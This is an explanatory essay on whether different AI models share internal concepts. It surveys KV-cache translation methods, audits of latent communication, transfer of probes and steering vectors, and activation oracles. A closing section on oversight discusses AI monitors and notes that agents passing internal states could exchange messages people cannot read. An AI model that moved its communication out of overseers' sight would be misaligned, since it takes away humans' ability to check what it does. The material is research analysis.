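Wentworth and Lorell's theorem tolerates errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that the agents' predictions match exactly. An earlier post from the same project, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, shows what can go wrong when they don't. Two agents, Alice and Bob, observe two strings of a million bits each. Alice is almost certain that the second string copies the first, and Bob is almost certain that the strings are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰.

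The divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits, which is tiny compared with the length of the strings. But Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit string, while Bob's is empty because he sees no connection to explain.

Some commenters questioned whether this is a defect, since a small amount of evidence should sometimes have a large effect. For example, one short paper with a decisive experiment can rightly change which concepts a researcher uses. Another reply was that models trained on slightly different data need not differ the way Alice and Bob do. That seems right, since Alice and Bob are nearly certain of opposite things, but the reply doesn't specify what kind of similarity would be enough.

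The post suggests a different natural latent, which each agent constructs by resampling parts of the data given the rest. In this example, the agents' versions differ by only about 100 bits in what they imply about the data. The post also proves a general bound for such latents, but it gets worse as the number of parts grows.

### What trained networks would have to satisfy

Mediation is hard to satisfy in a transformer. If X₁ is the first half of a document and X₂ is the second, the transformer's activations at any one point need not contain everything that connects the two, because it can look back at the first half. Only its full record of the first half is sure to contain everything, and that record grows with the text. In a state-space model, a fixed-size summary is the only link between the halves, so it satisfies mediation under the model's own predictions. Architecture may affect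 where a translatable variable could be found, but Wentworth and Lorell do not test any networks.

In the online discussion of *Natural Latents*, someone from the project warns that anyone applying the theory directly to language models is probably "very deeply confused". A commenter separately argues that people often care about things that ordinary observations don't come close to determining, and that these things fail the theory's redundancy condition.

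The theory may also miss information that exists only in a combination of parts, as a commenter on an earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, objected. If X₁ and X₂ are independent random bits, neither alone reveals whether they are equal. That can still matter to an agent, but it is not a natural latent over the two bits.

### A translation can exist without anyone finding it

Suppose Bob stores the coin's bias in encrypted form. His variable still satisfies mediation, and Alice's "mostly heads" is still nearly a function of it, but she can't compute that function without the key. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't limit how hard it is to find or compute.

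*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (Wentworth, 2024) describes a way, in principle, to construct natural latents within a single model without knowing in advance what they are. Matching the result to a variable in another model would take further work.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and has the goal of standing at the right-hand end. It then learns there are five positions, so its goal needs a new definition. To translate between the old model and the new one, De Blanc searched directly for a pair of maps that would let each model predict the other's movements and observations as well as possible.

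The search started from random maps and improved them step by step. It got stuck at several different solutions. The best of ten runs matched the ends correctly and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old ones. This translation preserved the goal but lost some detail. After a round trip through the four-position model, the middle position mapped back to itself only 28 per cent of the time. De Blanc notes that the method is impractical for large models.

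A linear map is much easier to find. Suppose two models each have 768 activations in their last layer, as the smallest GPT-2 does. If multiplying one model's activations by a fixed matrix always gave the other's, 768 suitably varied inputs would be enough to calculate that matrix. When researchers don't know whether such a matrix exists, they can train a translator on both models' activations for the same inputs, then test it on new ones.

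## Passing internal states between models without text

Several groups have trained translators of this kind so that one language model can use another's internal states directly. The sender passes its activations to the receiver, which inserts them into its own computation. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) calls this latent communication. It can be much faster than text, because the sender doesn't have to write a message token by token, and it may preserve information that a written message would lose. But people can't read what passes between the models.

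### Why activations do not transfer as they stand

Most of these methods send the KV cache. As a transformer reads a text, each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it computes a third list, the query q, compares it with the stored keys, and takes a weighted average of the values:

result = Σ wᵢ vᵢ, with each weight wᵢ proportional to exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

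Here kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, d is the length of a key, and the weights add up to 1.

The cache has a separate entry for every token in every layer. Suppose model A has 24 layers and stores 256 numbers per token in each, while model B has 28 layers and stores 2,048. A's cache then contains 6,144 numbers per token and B's contains 57,344. If A's tokenizer splits a sentence into ten tokens and B's into twelve, the entries also don't match one to one.

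Even two models of the same size and design cannot exchange caches directly if they were trained from different random starting weights, because the same position in a list of numbers has a different role in each model. Dery, Yahav and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment*, point out that these differences compound with depth because each layer works from the output of earlier layers. A translator has to learn which tokens and layers correspond, and how to convert the numbers so that the receiving model's queries match the right keys.

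### Stitching, reference inputs and embeddings

Model stitching joins parts of two networks with a small trained layer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* that a simple learned conversion is often enough to join them.

Relative representations, the 2023 method by Moschella and colleagues, replace that layer with a set of reference inputs, a₁ to a_k. Each network describes any other input x by its similarity to them:

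r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(a_k)))

Here e(x) is a network's list of activations for x. In the earlier six-word example, model B represents "horse" as (4, 3), "cart" as (5, 3) and "bus" as (9, 0), and its twin stores each pair in reverse order. With "cart" and "bus" as references, "horse" becomes (0.99, 0.80) in both models. But if the twin doubled the first number of every pair instead of reversing them, its similarity between "horse" and "bus" would be 0.94 instead of 0.80. The method therefore works only if the angles between inputs are similar in both networks. The receiving part of the network also has to be trained to use similarities instead of activations.

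Stitching and relative representations need inputs that both networks have processed. In 2025, Jha, Zhang, Shmatikov and Morris showed that text embeddings can be translated between models without such inputs. An embedding is a single list of numbers that summarises a whole text. Their method, vec2vec, learns from two separate collections of embeddings, one from each model, with no text known to appear in both. Its translations were close to the embeddings that the target model would have computed. This is good evidence of shared structure, but an embedding is much simpler than a KV cache, and no receiving model had to continue a computation from the translated embedding.

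### Cache-to-Cache

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, passed KV caches between language models from different families. Their method, C2C, works as follows:

1. The sender and the receiver read the same question, and each builds its own cache.
2. A program matches each of the receiver's tokens to the sender's token for the same piece of text. If there are several, it picks the one that covers the most text.
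3. The program pairs the models' last layers, then their second-to-last layers, and so on until the shallower model has no layers left.
4. For each pair of layers, a trained network called a fuser combines the two caches and computes an update in the receiver's format. A learned gate switches the update on or off for that layer.
5. The fuser adds the update to the receiver's cache, and the receiver answers from the result.

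In symbols, with Cₙ as the receiver's cache at layer n, Sₙ as the matching part of the sender's cache and Fₙ as the fuser:

new cache at layer n = Cₙ + Fₙ(Cₙ, Sₙ)

Training changes only the fusers, not the two models. It used 500,000 examples from a general instruction dataset and adjusted the fusers to raise the probability that the receiver gave to the words of the correct response.

In the main test, the receiver was Qwen3-0.6B and the senders were Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B-Base. These are all transformers, but they differ in size and training, and Llama also has a different developer and tokenizer. Averaged over four multiple-choice benchmarks, the receiver scored 37.0 per cent alone and 48.0, 46.6 and 48.8 per cent with the three senders' caches, respectively. When the senders wrote out an analysis for the receiver to read, it scored 42.6, 42.4 and 45.8 per cent. Text was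 also slower, taking 1.6 seconds per question with Qwen2.5-0.5B on one benchmark, compared with 0.45 seconds by cache.

A Gemma-3 sender also helped Qwen3-0.6B more by passing its cache than by sending text. When Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen2.5-0.5B swapped roles, Qwen2.5-0.5B, now the receiver, gained 5 points from the cache and lost 6 from the text.

The comparison with text gives C2C an advantage, because its fusers were trained and the text exchange was not. When Fu and colleagues trained the receiver itself, with no sender, it scored 41.5 per cent, almost as high as when it was given Qwen2.5-0.5B's written analysis. The fusers for this pair are also large, with 478 million weights compared with the receiver's 596 million.

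A second control, which used a copy of the receiver as the sender, casts more doubt on how much the sender contributes. C2C still reached 46.4 per cent, so 9.5 of the 11 points gained with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sender did not require a different model. Fu and colleagues conclude that a different sender adds complementary understanding, but it added only 1.5 points in this test.

The receiver also depends heavily on its own processing of the question. In a two-dimensional plot, translated caches from Qwen3-4B fell among Qwen3-0.6B's own caches, which Fu and colleagues take as evidence that caches are generally convertible. But when a translated cache from Qwen2.5-0.5B replaced the receiver's cache instead of adding to it, the average score was 20.7 per cent. Guessing would score about 25 per cent, so activations can apparently resemble the receiver's own without being usable.

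### A shared space for several models

Each set of C2C fusers works for one sender and one receiver, so ten models would need 10 × 9 = 90 sets to communicate in every direction. Dery and colleagues instead give each model two adapters, one that translates its cache into a common format and one that translates the common format back into its own. Ten models then need 20 adapters, and an eleventh needs two more.

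The experiments used small Gemma-2 models with 100 to 400 million weights, all transformers with the same tokenizer. The sender processed the beginning of a text, usually 128 tokens, and the receiver used the translated cache to predict the rest. The adapters were trained to improve these predictions rather than, more directly, to reproduce the receiver's own cache, because small errors in a cache can cause large errors in prediction and even a perfect copy could not do better than the original.

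The method worked between an early and a late stage of the same model, between versions specialised in Russian and Spanish, between three models with different starting weights, and between a model with 4 layers and one with 16. With enough training, receivers predicted the text about as well from a translated cache as from their own, and sometimes better. A weaker model improved when it received a stronger one's cache. But a model could also improve when its own cache was translated into the shared space and back, so the adapters' extra computation explains some of the benefit. Dery and colleagues also report that soft prompts, lists of numbers trained to make a model do a particular task, worked on other models after translation.

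### Different tokenizers and different texts

Two later methods work with models that have different tokenizers and don't require matching tokens in the two caches. *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) translates one model's cache of a passage and uses it in place of the cache the receiver would normally compute. This is harder than C2C's task, where the receiver keeps its own cache. The method trains several translators for each pair of models, and a router chooses among them for each token. Part of the training pushes the activations in the receiver's later layers towards what they would have been with the original passage.

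Results also depend on which layers are translated. In a test that translated one GPT-2's cache for another GPT-2, six adjacent layers at a time, the middle layers gave the best results. Lee and colleagues explain that errors in early layers spread through more layers, while errors in late layers leave little chance for correction.

The main test used Llama-3.2 with 3 billion weights and Gemma-3 and Qwen3 with 4 billion each. Across the six sender-receiver pairs of different models, receivers averaged 57.6 per cent on questions with fixed answer options, compared with 60.8 per cent when they processed the passages themselves. The loss depended on which model was sending and which was receiving. Gemma's accuracy fell only from 43.4 to 43.3 per cent with Llama's translated caches, while Llama's fell from 67.4 to 57.2 per cent with Gemma's.

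On questions whose answers are phrases from the passage, receivers scored 0.42 with translated caches and 0.37 with their own, on a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. A translation can't contain more about the passage than the passage itself, so the translators probably also learned to make receivers answer in the short form that the test rewards.

Lee and colleagues report accuracy 1.5 times that of the best earlier method, but their comparisons with C2C and the shared space are weak. They used only the version of C2C that replaces the receiver's cache, and that version had already failed in the original study. Their version of the shared space scored zero even when Llama sent its cache to itself, which suggests a problem with the set-up or too little training.

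Liu and colleagues gave the two models different evidence. For a question that depends on two facts, the sender might get one and the receiver the other. Their translator, XKV, has only 4.55 million trainable weights. It condenses both models' caches into a short joint summary, and each position in the receiver's cache retrieves its own update from that summary. They tested Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B in all nine combinations, including each model with itself. The average score was 52.4 with XKV and 48.9 with text, although the text exchange again had no training.

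XKV's scores hardly depended on the sender. For any given receiver, changing the sender moved the average by at most 1.7 points, while changing the receiver moved it by up to 20. All three senders may have passed on the evidence equally well, or the receivers may have made little use of it and gained mainly from the translator's training. Liu and colleagues report no scores for the receivers alone, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

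| Method | What the sender passes on | What needs training | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model stitching | Activations from one layer | A small joining layer for each pair | Image networks | Early layers easier to exchange than later ones |
| Relative representations | Similarities to reference inputs | The receiving part, but not each new pair | Separately trained networks, including for different languages | Exchange without a trained joining layer |
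| vec2vec | Text embeddings | A translator, without paired texts | Text-embedding models of different designs | Translations close to the target's own embeddings |
| C2C | KV cache | Fusers for each pair and direction | Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 | 46.6 to 48.8% in the main test, against 37.0% for the receiver alone |
| Shared space | KV cache | Two adapters for each model | Gemma-2 with one tokenizer | Predictions about as good as with the receiver's own cache |
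| Mixture of Translators | KV cache of a passage | Several translators for each pair and direction | Llama-3.2, Gemma-3, Qwen3 | 57.6%, against 60.8% with the original passage |
| XKV | KV cache, condensed into a summary | One translator for each pair and direction | Qwen3, Gemma-3, Llama-3.2 | Average score of 52.4, against 48.9 with text |

### Whether the receiver uses the content

A KV cache can change the receiving model's score simply by being there, just as extra text can. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) uses a causal audit to separate this effect from the effect of the message's content. The audit tested LatentMAS, a system in which copies of one model pass each other their KV caches. The copies have the same weights, so the system needs no translator.

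Zhang and Emu compared the receiver's accuracy with no message, with the sender's message about the current problem, and with a message of similar length about another problem from the same test. The total effect then splits into two parts:

matched − none = (mismatched − none) + (matched − mismatched)

The first part is the effect of receiving any message, and the second is the effect of the message being about the right problem. The table shows both in percentage points for two mathematics tests, GSM8K and the harder MATH-500.

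| Test and model | Any message | Right content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −6.2 | +5.2 | −1.0 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | +4.0 | −2.3 | +1.7 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | +8.3 | +6.7 | +15.0 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | +8.1 | +1.9 | +10.0 |

On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B kept four fifths of its gain when the message was about a different problem. On GSM8K, the total effect for Qwen3-4B was close to zero only because two larger effects nearly canceled out. These tests used only 40 to 100 problems, and the effect of the right content was clearly above zero only for Qwen3-4B.

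In a fourth condition, the receiver produced a message for itself using the same amount of computation. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B did about as well with its own message as with the sender's, so even when a message's content is useful, it doesn't have to come from a second model.

*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) reports a larger audit, with 500 questions per condition and several repetitions. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored only 1.5 points higher with the right cache than with a mismatched one, and Qwen3-8B scored the same with both. On medical exam questions, Qwen3-8B scored 75.2 per cent with the right cache, 74.8 with a mismatched one and 60.5 with a cache of all zeros. Comparing the right cache only with the all-zero cache would have suggested that communication added almost 15 points.

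The receiver could have solved many of these problems without help, so Cheng, Das and Ramnath built a test in which it needed the sender's content. The sender saw a list pairing four invented names with four invented words. The receiver saw one of the words and had to choose the matching name from four options. The program made up new names and words each time, so neither model could know the answer from training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers over three runs.

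| System | Right cache | Cache for another question | Cache with an irrelevant list | All zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS, Qwen3-8B to a copy | 100.0 | 11.1 | 24.3 | 1.8 |
| KVComm, Qwen3-8B to a copy | 31.6 | 22.6 | 23.8 | 24.3 |
| C2C, Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 23.0 | 22.7 | 21.3 | 6.0 |

With LatentMAS, the receiver clearly used the content. When it got the cache for another question, about 64 per cent of its answers matched that cache's list, which explains why it scored below chance on its own question. This is the same kind of evidence as seeing a receiver follow a planted error in a trace. When the receiver got the cache for its own question, results were similar with two other sizes of Qwen3 and with Microsoft's phi-4, and somewhat lower, at about 85 per cent, with Mistral-Nemo-12B. KVComm, which passes on only some of the layers (11 of 36 in this test), conveyed much less.

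C2C is the only one of the three that connected different models, and Cheng, Das and Ramnath could not detect any transfer of the sender's list. The large gap between the results with real caches and with zeroed ones shows only that a normal cache disrupts the receiver less than a zeroed one. The test may be unfair to C2C, because C2C was designed for two models that read the same text and was not trained on lists that only the sender could see. Cheng, Das and Ramnath tested one released version and do not claim that its gains on ordinary benchmarks are false.

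Some of those gains may still come from chance changes in the receiver's answers. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) considers an ideal selector that picks, for each question, the better of the receiver's own answer and its answer with a message. As controls, the researchers changed the same number of answers by rotating the answer options or supplying a message about another question. These controls typically produced about three quarters of the real gain, and more than C2C in four of seven groups of questions. The controls changed answers to different questions than the real messages did, so the comparison doesn't establish how much of C2C's gain came from the messages' content.

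How much of a cache the receiver needs also depends on what it has already read. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) removed parts of the cache that one copy of Qwen3-4B sent to another, and found that the receiver's sensitivity to the loss changed when it could also see the original text. Tests of new methods should therefore include questions the receiver can't answer alone, as well as mismatched messages. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026), which studies models that refine a whole draft at once instead of adding one token at a time, already treats mismatched messages as a necessary control.

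### Learned translation and first contact

LatentMAS shows that copies of a model can use each other's caches without training on them, but Llama-3.2-3B could not use a cache passed from another copy by this method. Every successful cache method in the table for different language models relied on a translator trained on states from both. This is acquired intelligibility because the translator had to learn, even though neither model's weights changed.

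A high score with a trained translator shows that the system as a whole can do the task. The translator may convert what the sender computed, do part of the task itself, or cause the receiver to answer in the expected form. Testing with a mismatched cache can help distinguish these possibilities, because it keeps the translator and removes only the correct content.

The amount of training a translator needs could still indicate how close two models are, much as the speed of learning to translate did for Romance languages. Dery and colleagues found signs that translating from a later stage of a model to an earlier one takes less data than the reverse. But the studies use different translators, data and tests, so their results can't rank pairs of model families. The studies also cover only transformers. A pure state-space model has no KV cache, so exchanging states with one would need a different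 kind of translator.

This work provides little evidence about whether different models can exchange internal states when they first interact. Relative representations come closest to allowing this, since they need no training for a new pair, but both networks must first process the same reference inputs, and the receiver must already use similarities to those inputs. Two language models can exchange English immediately, but they have no common format for their caches.

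## What it implies for interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside models, and researchers have to redo much of the work for each new model. If different models share concepts, a tool that finds a concept in one might also find it in another. One model might even be able to explain another's activations to people in words.

### Moving probes and steering vectors

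A steering vector pushes a model towards a concept, whereas a probe detects one. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and a high total suggests that the concept is present.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) moved both tools between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, which differ in developer, tokenizer, training data and size. They fitted linear maps between the models' activations on 12,800 neutral Wikipedia texts, so the maps were not trained specifically on truthfulness and sentiment, the concepts in the main test.

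Probes and steering vectors need different conversions. Suppose the receiver stores the same two numbers as the sender but doubles the first, so that (a, b) becomes (2a, b). A steering vector that adds 1 to both numbers must then become (2, 1). A probe that computes a + b must become (½, 1), because the receiver's first number is already twice as large. If M is the map from sender to receiver and N the map back:

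steering vector in the receiver = M × steering vector in the sender

probe in the receiver = Nᵀ × probe in the sender

The second rule follows from replacing the sender's activations h with Nh′, their estimate from the receiver's activations h′. The probe's score w · h then becomes w · Nh′, which equals (Nᵀw) · h′.

Sadeghi and Becker measured how often a probe ranked a text with the concept above one without it, which guessing would do 50 per cent of the time. The models' own probes were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time, and the moved probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of that advantage over guessing. A probe that is right 97 per cent of the time and keeps 85 per cent of its advantage would be right about 90 per cent of the time after the move (50 + 0.85 × 47). Moved steering vectors had 44 to 93 per cent of the effect of the receiver's own vector.

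Steering lost more than probing in 11 of the 12 tests, but the comparison favours probes because their scores are close to the maximum. On a scale without a ceiling, the probes kept 65 to 79 per cent, and steering did worse in 9 of the 12 tests. Some of the loss may also come from the maps, which fitted the test material less well than the neutral texts. Nine of the 12 results were inconclusive under the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance.

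Moving a probe to a new model saves little work for a concept such as sentiment, because anyone with labelled reviews can run them through the new model and build a probe directly. Transfer is more useful when a direction is hard to find. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes finding steering vectors in a small model and mapping them to a larger one. This seems to work within a model family. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), steering vectors from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion weights mostly affected the 8-billion-weight model in much the same way as the original vectors did.

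### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, with nearly all of the amounts a₁, a₂, … equal to zero

The directions d₁, d₂ and so on are called features. The autoencoder learns them without labels, as it is trained to reproduce many activations using few features for each. One feature might be active mainly on the names of cities. Researchers hope that features are easier to interpret than single activations, but there are many features to interpret. One set for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,000 per layer.

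Reusing features could save more work than reusing a probe. Sadeghi and Becker describe a 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues used linear maps to transfer sparse autoencoders between models of different sizes in one family. That result does not show whether the features would transfer to another family.

### Directions for words

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested a large set of steering directions across families. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to write that word, at that point or later:

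v = Jᵀu

Here u is the list of output weights for the word, and J describes how the last layer's activations respond on average to small changes at the chosen layer.

They then looked for a rotation that turns one model's directions into another's. For each of 56 pairs of models from different families, they fitted the rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. The models were Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 transformers.

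Steering a model towards "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy" more than "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow measured such side effects on about 2,500 words and compared those of the moved vector with those of the receiver's own vector. When they moved the vector with a rotation, the rank correlation was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in the late ones. The best linear map, which can also stretch the directions, reached 0.85 and 0.78. The paper's main figure of 92 per cent compares the rotation with this map, not with the receiver's own vector. The correlations measure the pattern of the side effects, not their strength.

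Transfer was much weaker between language models and image classifiers that had never processed text. A vector from a language model raised the intended class's score 23 per cent as much as the classifier's own vector did, and transfer in the other direction reached 20 per cent. Two thirds of the rise in the classifiers' scores went to closely related classes. Much of what transferred was therefore a broad category, which fits the earlier finding that vision and language models disagree on detail.

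Similar activations did not guarantee a close match in this test of how activations affect outputs. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned from images without labels, have activations similar to those of language models, but they matched language models less well than a control with randomised layers did.

Neither Sadeghi and Becker nor Murphy and Brostow tested a pure state-space model such as Mamba. The earlier comparison of Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M measured only how similar their layers were, not whether a probe or steering vector from one would work in the other. There is no obvious technical obstacle to testing this, because Mamba also computes a list of activations for each token at each layer, so researchers could fit the same kind of linear map. If both models had learned from the same text, the result would show the effect of architecture much more clearly than comparisons between different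 developers' models do.

### Models of materials

*Platonic representation of foundation machine learning interatomic potentials* (Li and Walsh, 2025) makes this kind of comparison outside language. It studies seven models that predict the energy of a material and the forces on its atoms. The models are four versions of MACE, two versions of Orb-v3, and SevenNet. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, and Imperial College's news article, *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* (Kakar), describes the result as a common internal language.

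The models represent each atom with a list of numbers, 128 of them in MACE and 256 in Orb. Li and Walsh used relative representations to make the lists comparable, with 100 atoms as the reference inputs. Elements from the same group of the periodic table then lay close together in all seven models. This pattern did not appear in an untrained network, so it must come from training.

The agreement was much weaker for nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, their overlap stayed below 0.38 for every pair of models and was close to zero between the Orb models and the other five. Architecture probably explains Orb's low overlap. Rotating a crystal does not change its energy, and the designs of MACE and SevenNet account for such symmetries, while Orb's does not. Both Orb models learned from the same dataset as SevenNet and one of the MACE models, so a difference in data cannot explain the low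 overlap. The reference atoms may have contributed, because Li and Walsh chose them using a MACE model.

They also combined representations from two models. They represented a chemical reaction as its products minus its reactants, took the reactants from the largest MACE model and the products from another model, and compared the result with the MACE model's own reaction vector. The similarity ranged from 0.38 to 0.92. This overstates how compatible the models are, because both vectors in each comparison used the same MACE reactants. One Orb model's similarity was 0.48 with its own reactants and 0.82 with MACE's. No model used the combined vector to predict anything, so the test doesn't show that one model can work with another's representation.

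The comparison did draw attention to a fault in Orb. When Li and Walsh rotated a crystal, Orb's representation of it changed, and Orb also mispredicted the crystal's vibrations. But researchers could have found the fault by examining Orb alone, since it was also visible in Orb's original activations.

### Activation oracles

For language models, some researchers now train one model to explain another's activations to people. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, do this in four steps:

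1. They run the target, the model they want to explain, on a text and record its activations at one layer.
2. They write a question with a placeholder for each recorded list of activations, such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. They add each list to the oracle's own activations at the matching placeholder.
4. They train the oracle to give the correct answer.

With v as the recorded activations and h as the oracle's own, the third step is:

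h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives every recorded vector the same magnitude as the oracle's activations at that point, whichever layer the vector came from. Training used about a million examples, including questions about the target's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and requests for the words before or after a passage.

Each oracle works for one model because it starts as a copy of that model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that the model's activations therefore have the right length to go straight into the oracle. The copy's activations also follow much the same internal format as the model's, whereas an unrelated model would need a translator. Training an oracle takes fairly little compute, ten hours on one H100 for Qwen3-8B, so there is little need to share one between models whose weights are public.

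An oracle can also be used on fine-tuned versions of its target. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals.

Such results are hard to interpret if the word or fact is also in the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the text from the activations and answer from that. An oracle that recovers "I loved this film" can call the review positive without revealing anything about how the target processed it. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people and gave the models only a person's name. Oracles for the open-weight models answered about 14 per cent of questions about those people correctly,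 compared with about 5 per cent without oracle training. The models answered over 80 per cent correctly when asked directly, so the oracles recovered only a small part of what the models had learned.

Oracles also give wrong answers without expressing doubt, and their answers may omit concepts that are present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

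### Whether a model explains itself best

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the explanations that a target model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave of itself with those that other models gave of it. Each explainer learned to describe features from the target's sparse autoencoders, then had to describe unseen features and ordinary activations. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B also received a trained linear layer that converted the target's activations into their own format.

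In the table, the scores for features measure how closely the descriptions matched reference descriptions. The other scores measure how well a description predicted where in a text the direction would be active. Both are out of 100.

| Explainer | Features | Full activations | Differences between activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
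| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained conversion at the start | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, conversion trained beforehand | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

Qwen3-8B described Llama's features almost as well as Llama did. This is some evidence that a model can interpret features from another model family, though only after training on many examples. On full activations, which it had not trained on, Qwen did worse than an untrained copy of Llama and worse than copying the description of the most similar feature. Its skill apparently did not extend far beyond the kind of input it was trained on.

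Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals. But Llama-3-8B did just as well as the target despite being a different model, so performance may instead depend on how similar the two models' activations are. The 70-billion-parameter model's results also suggest this, since its score on full activations rose from 12.6 to 33.8 when the conversion had been trained beforehand to match the two models' activations.

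Two other tests used Qwen3-8B as the target. In the first, the explainers predicted how Qwen's answer would change after an experimenter replaced some of its activations. Qwen was exactly right in 64.0 per cent of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 54.1 per cent. In the second, they predicted Qwen's answer to a multiple-choice question after a hint such as "Hint: A" was removed. Qwen scored 83.4 per cent and Llama 58.1 per cent. Qwen may have done better on the second test by working out its own answer to the question, without any special insight into how it had used the hint.

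Results from other tests conflict on whether such an advantage exists. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict both their own behaviour and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other model predicted its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, also cites a finding that models predict their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) no better than they predict other models'.

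*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found an advantage for self-explanation in untranslated text. It replaced a model's explanation of its answer with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. A third model, from outside both families, then used the explanation to predict the first model's behaviour. Models' own explanations were more useful for prediction, even when the other model was stronger. The advantage may therefore depend on the task, and researchers should not assume that a model is its own best interpreter.

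### New words for machine concepts

Activation oracles answer in ordinary language, which may lack a word for what they find. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and machines have different concepts and need new words to discuss the differences. One of its examples is AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised experts in the second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The program may have recognised a pattern that no player had a name for.

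A long description could sometimes serve the same purpose, but a single new word is easier to reuse and combine with others. A new word also guards against false familiarity. If researchers find an activation that rises with positive film reviews and label it "sentiment", they may overlook how it differs from what people mean by sentiment.

As with Gemma's word for single-sentence answers, training changes only the list of numbers that represents the new word. Researchers collect pairs of responses in which one fits the concept better, put the word in the prompt, and adjust the list until the model prefers the response that fits better. People can judge the pairs for a human concept, such as variety, but the preferences have to come from the model for a machine concept, such as what the model counts as a good response.

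At first, the new word works only in that model, because its list of numbers has no meaning in another. Dery and colleagues translated soft prompts, which are also trained lists of numbers, between models, which suggests that the word could be moved too. But even if two models then responded to the word in the same way, a person might still not know what it meant. For example, "lack" made both Gemma and Gemini write shorter answers, an effect that a person would be unlikely to guess from the word.

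Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, but argue that a useful new word should name something just beyond what people already know, so that they can learn it. In one experiment they cite, Schut and colleagues identified concepts in the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. This is encouraging, but the learners were among the best players in the world, and chess gives a clear way to check whether a move is good.

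Hewitt and colleagues also reject the idea that larger models will close the gap by themselves. They expect models that surpass people to develop concepts that are harder for people to follow, though this is a prediction and not a measurement. Models could still become more alike, since they could converge on concepts that people do not share. A new word for such a concept would help a person understand it only if the person could use the word to predict what the model would do in cases they had not seen.

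## What it implies for oversight

Models now write more than people can read, so developers use other models to read it. Developers typically have one frontier agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out tasks. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well we can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

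Intelligibility between models is useful for oversight because a monitor has to understand an agent's text to catch an error in it. But two agents that understand each other may also exchange messages that people can't follow, so the effect on oversight depends on who else can read those messages.

| Same model | Other family | Person | Example | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Reasoning in ordinary language | Helps: people can check the message and the monitor's verdict |
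| Yes | Mostly | With difficulty | Garbled text about invented facts | Mixed: another developer's model can monitor, but people depend on its report |
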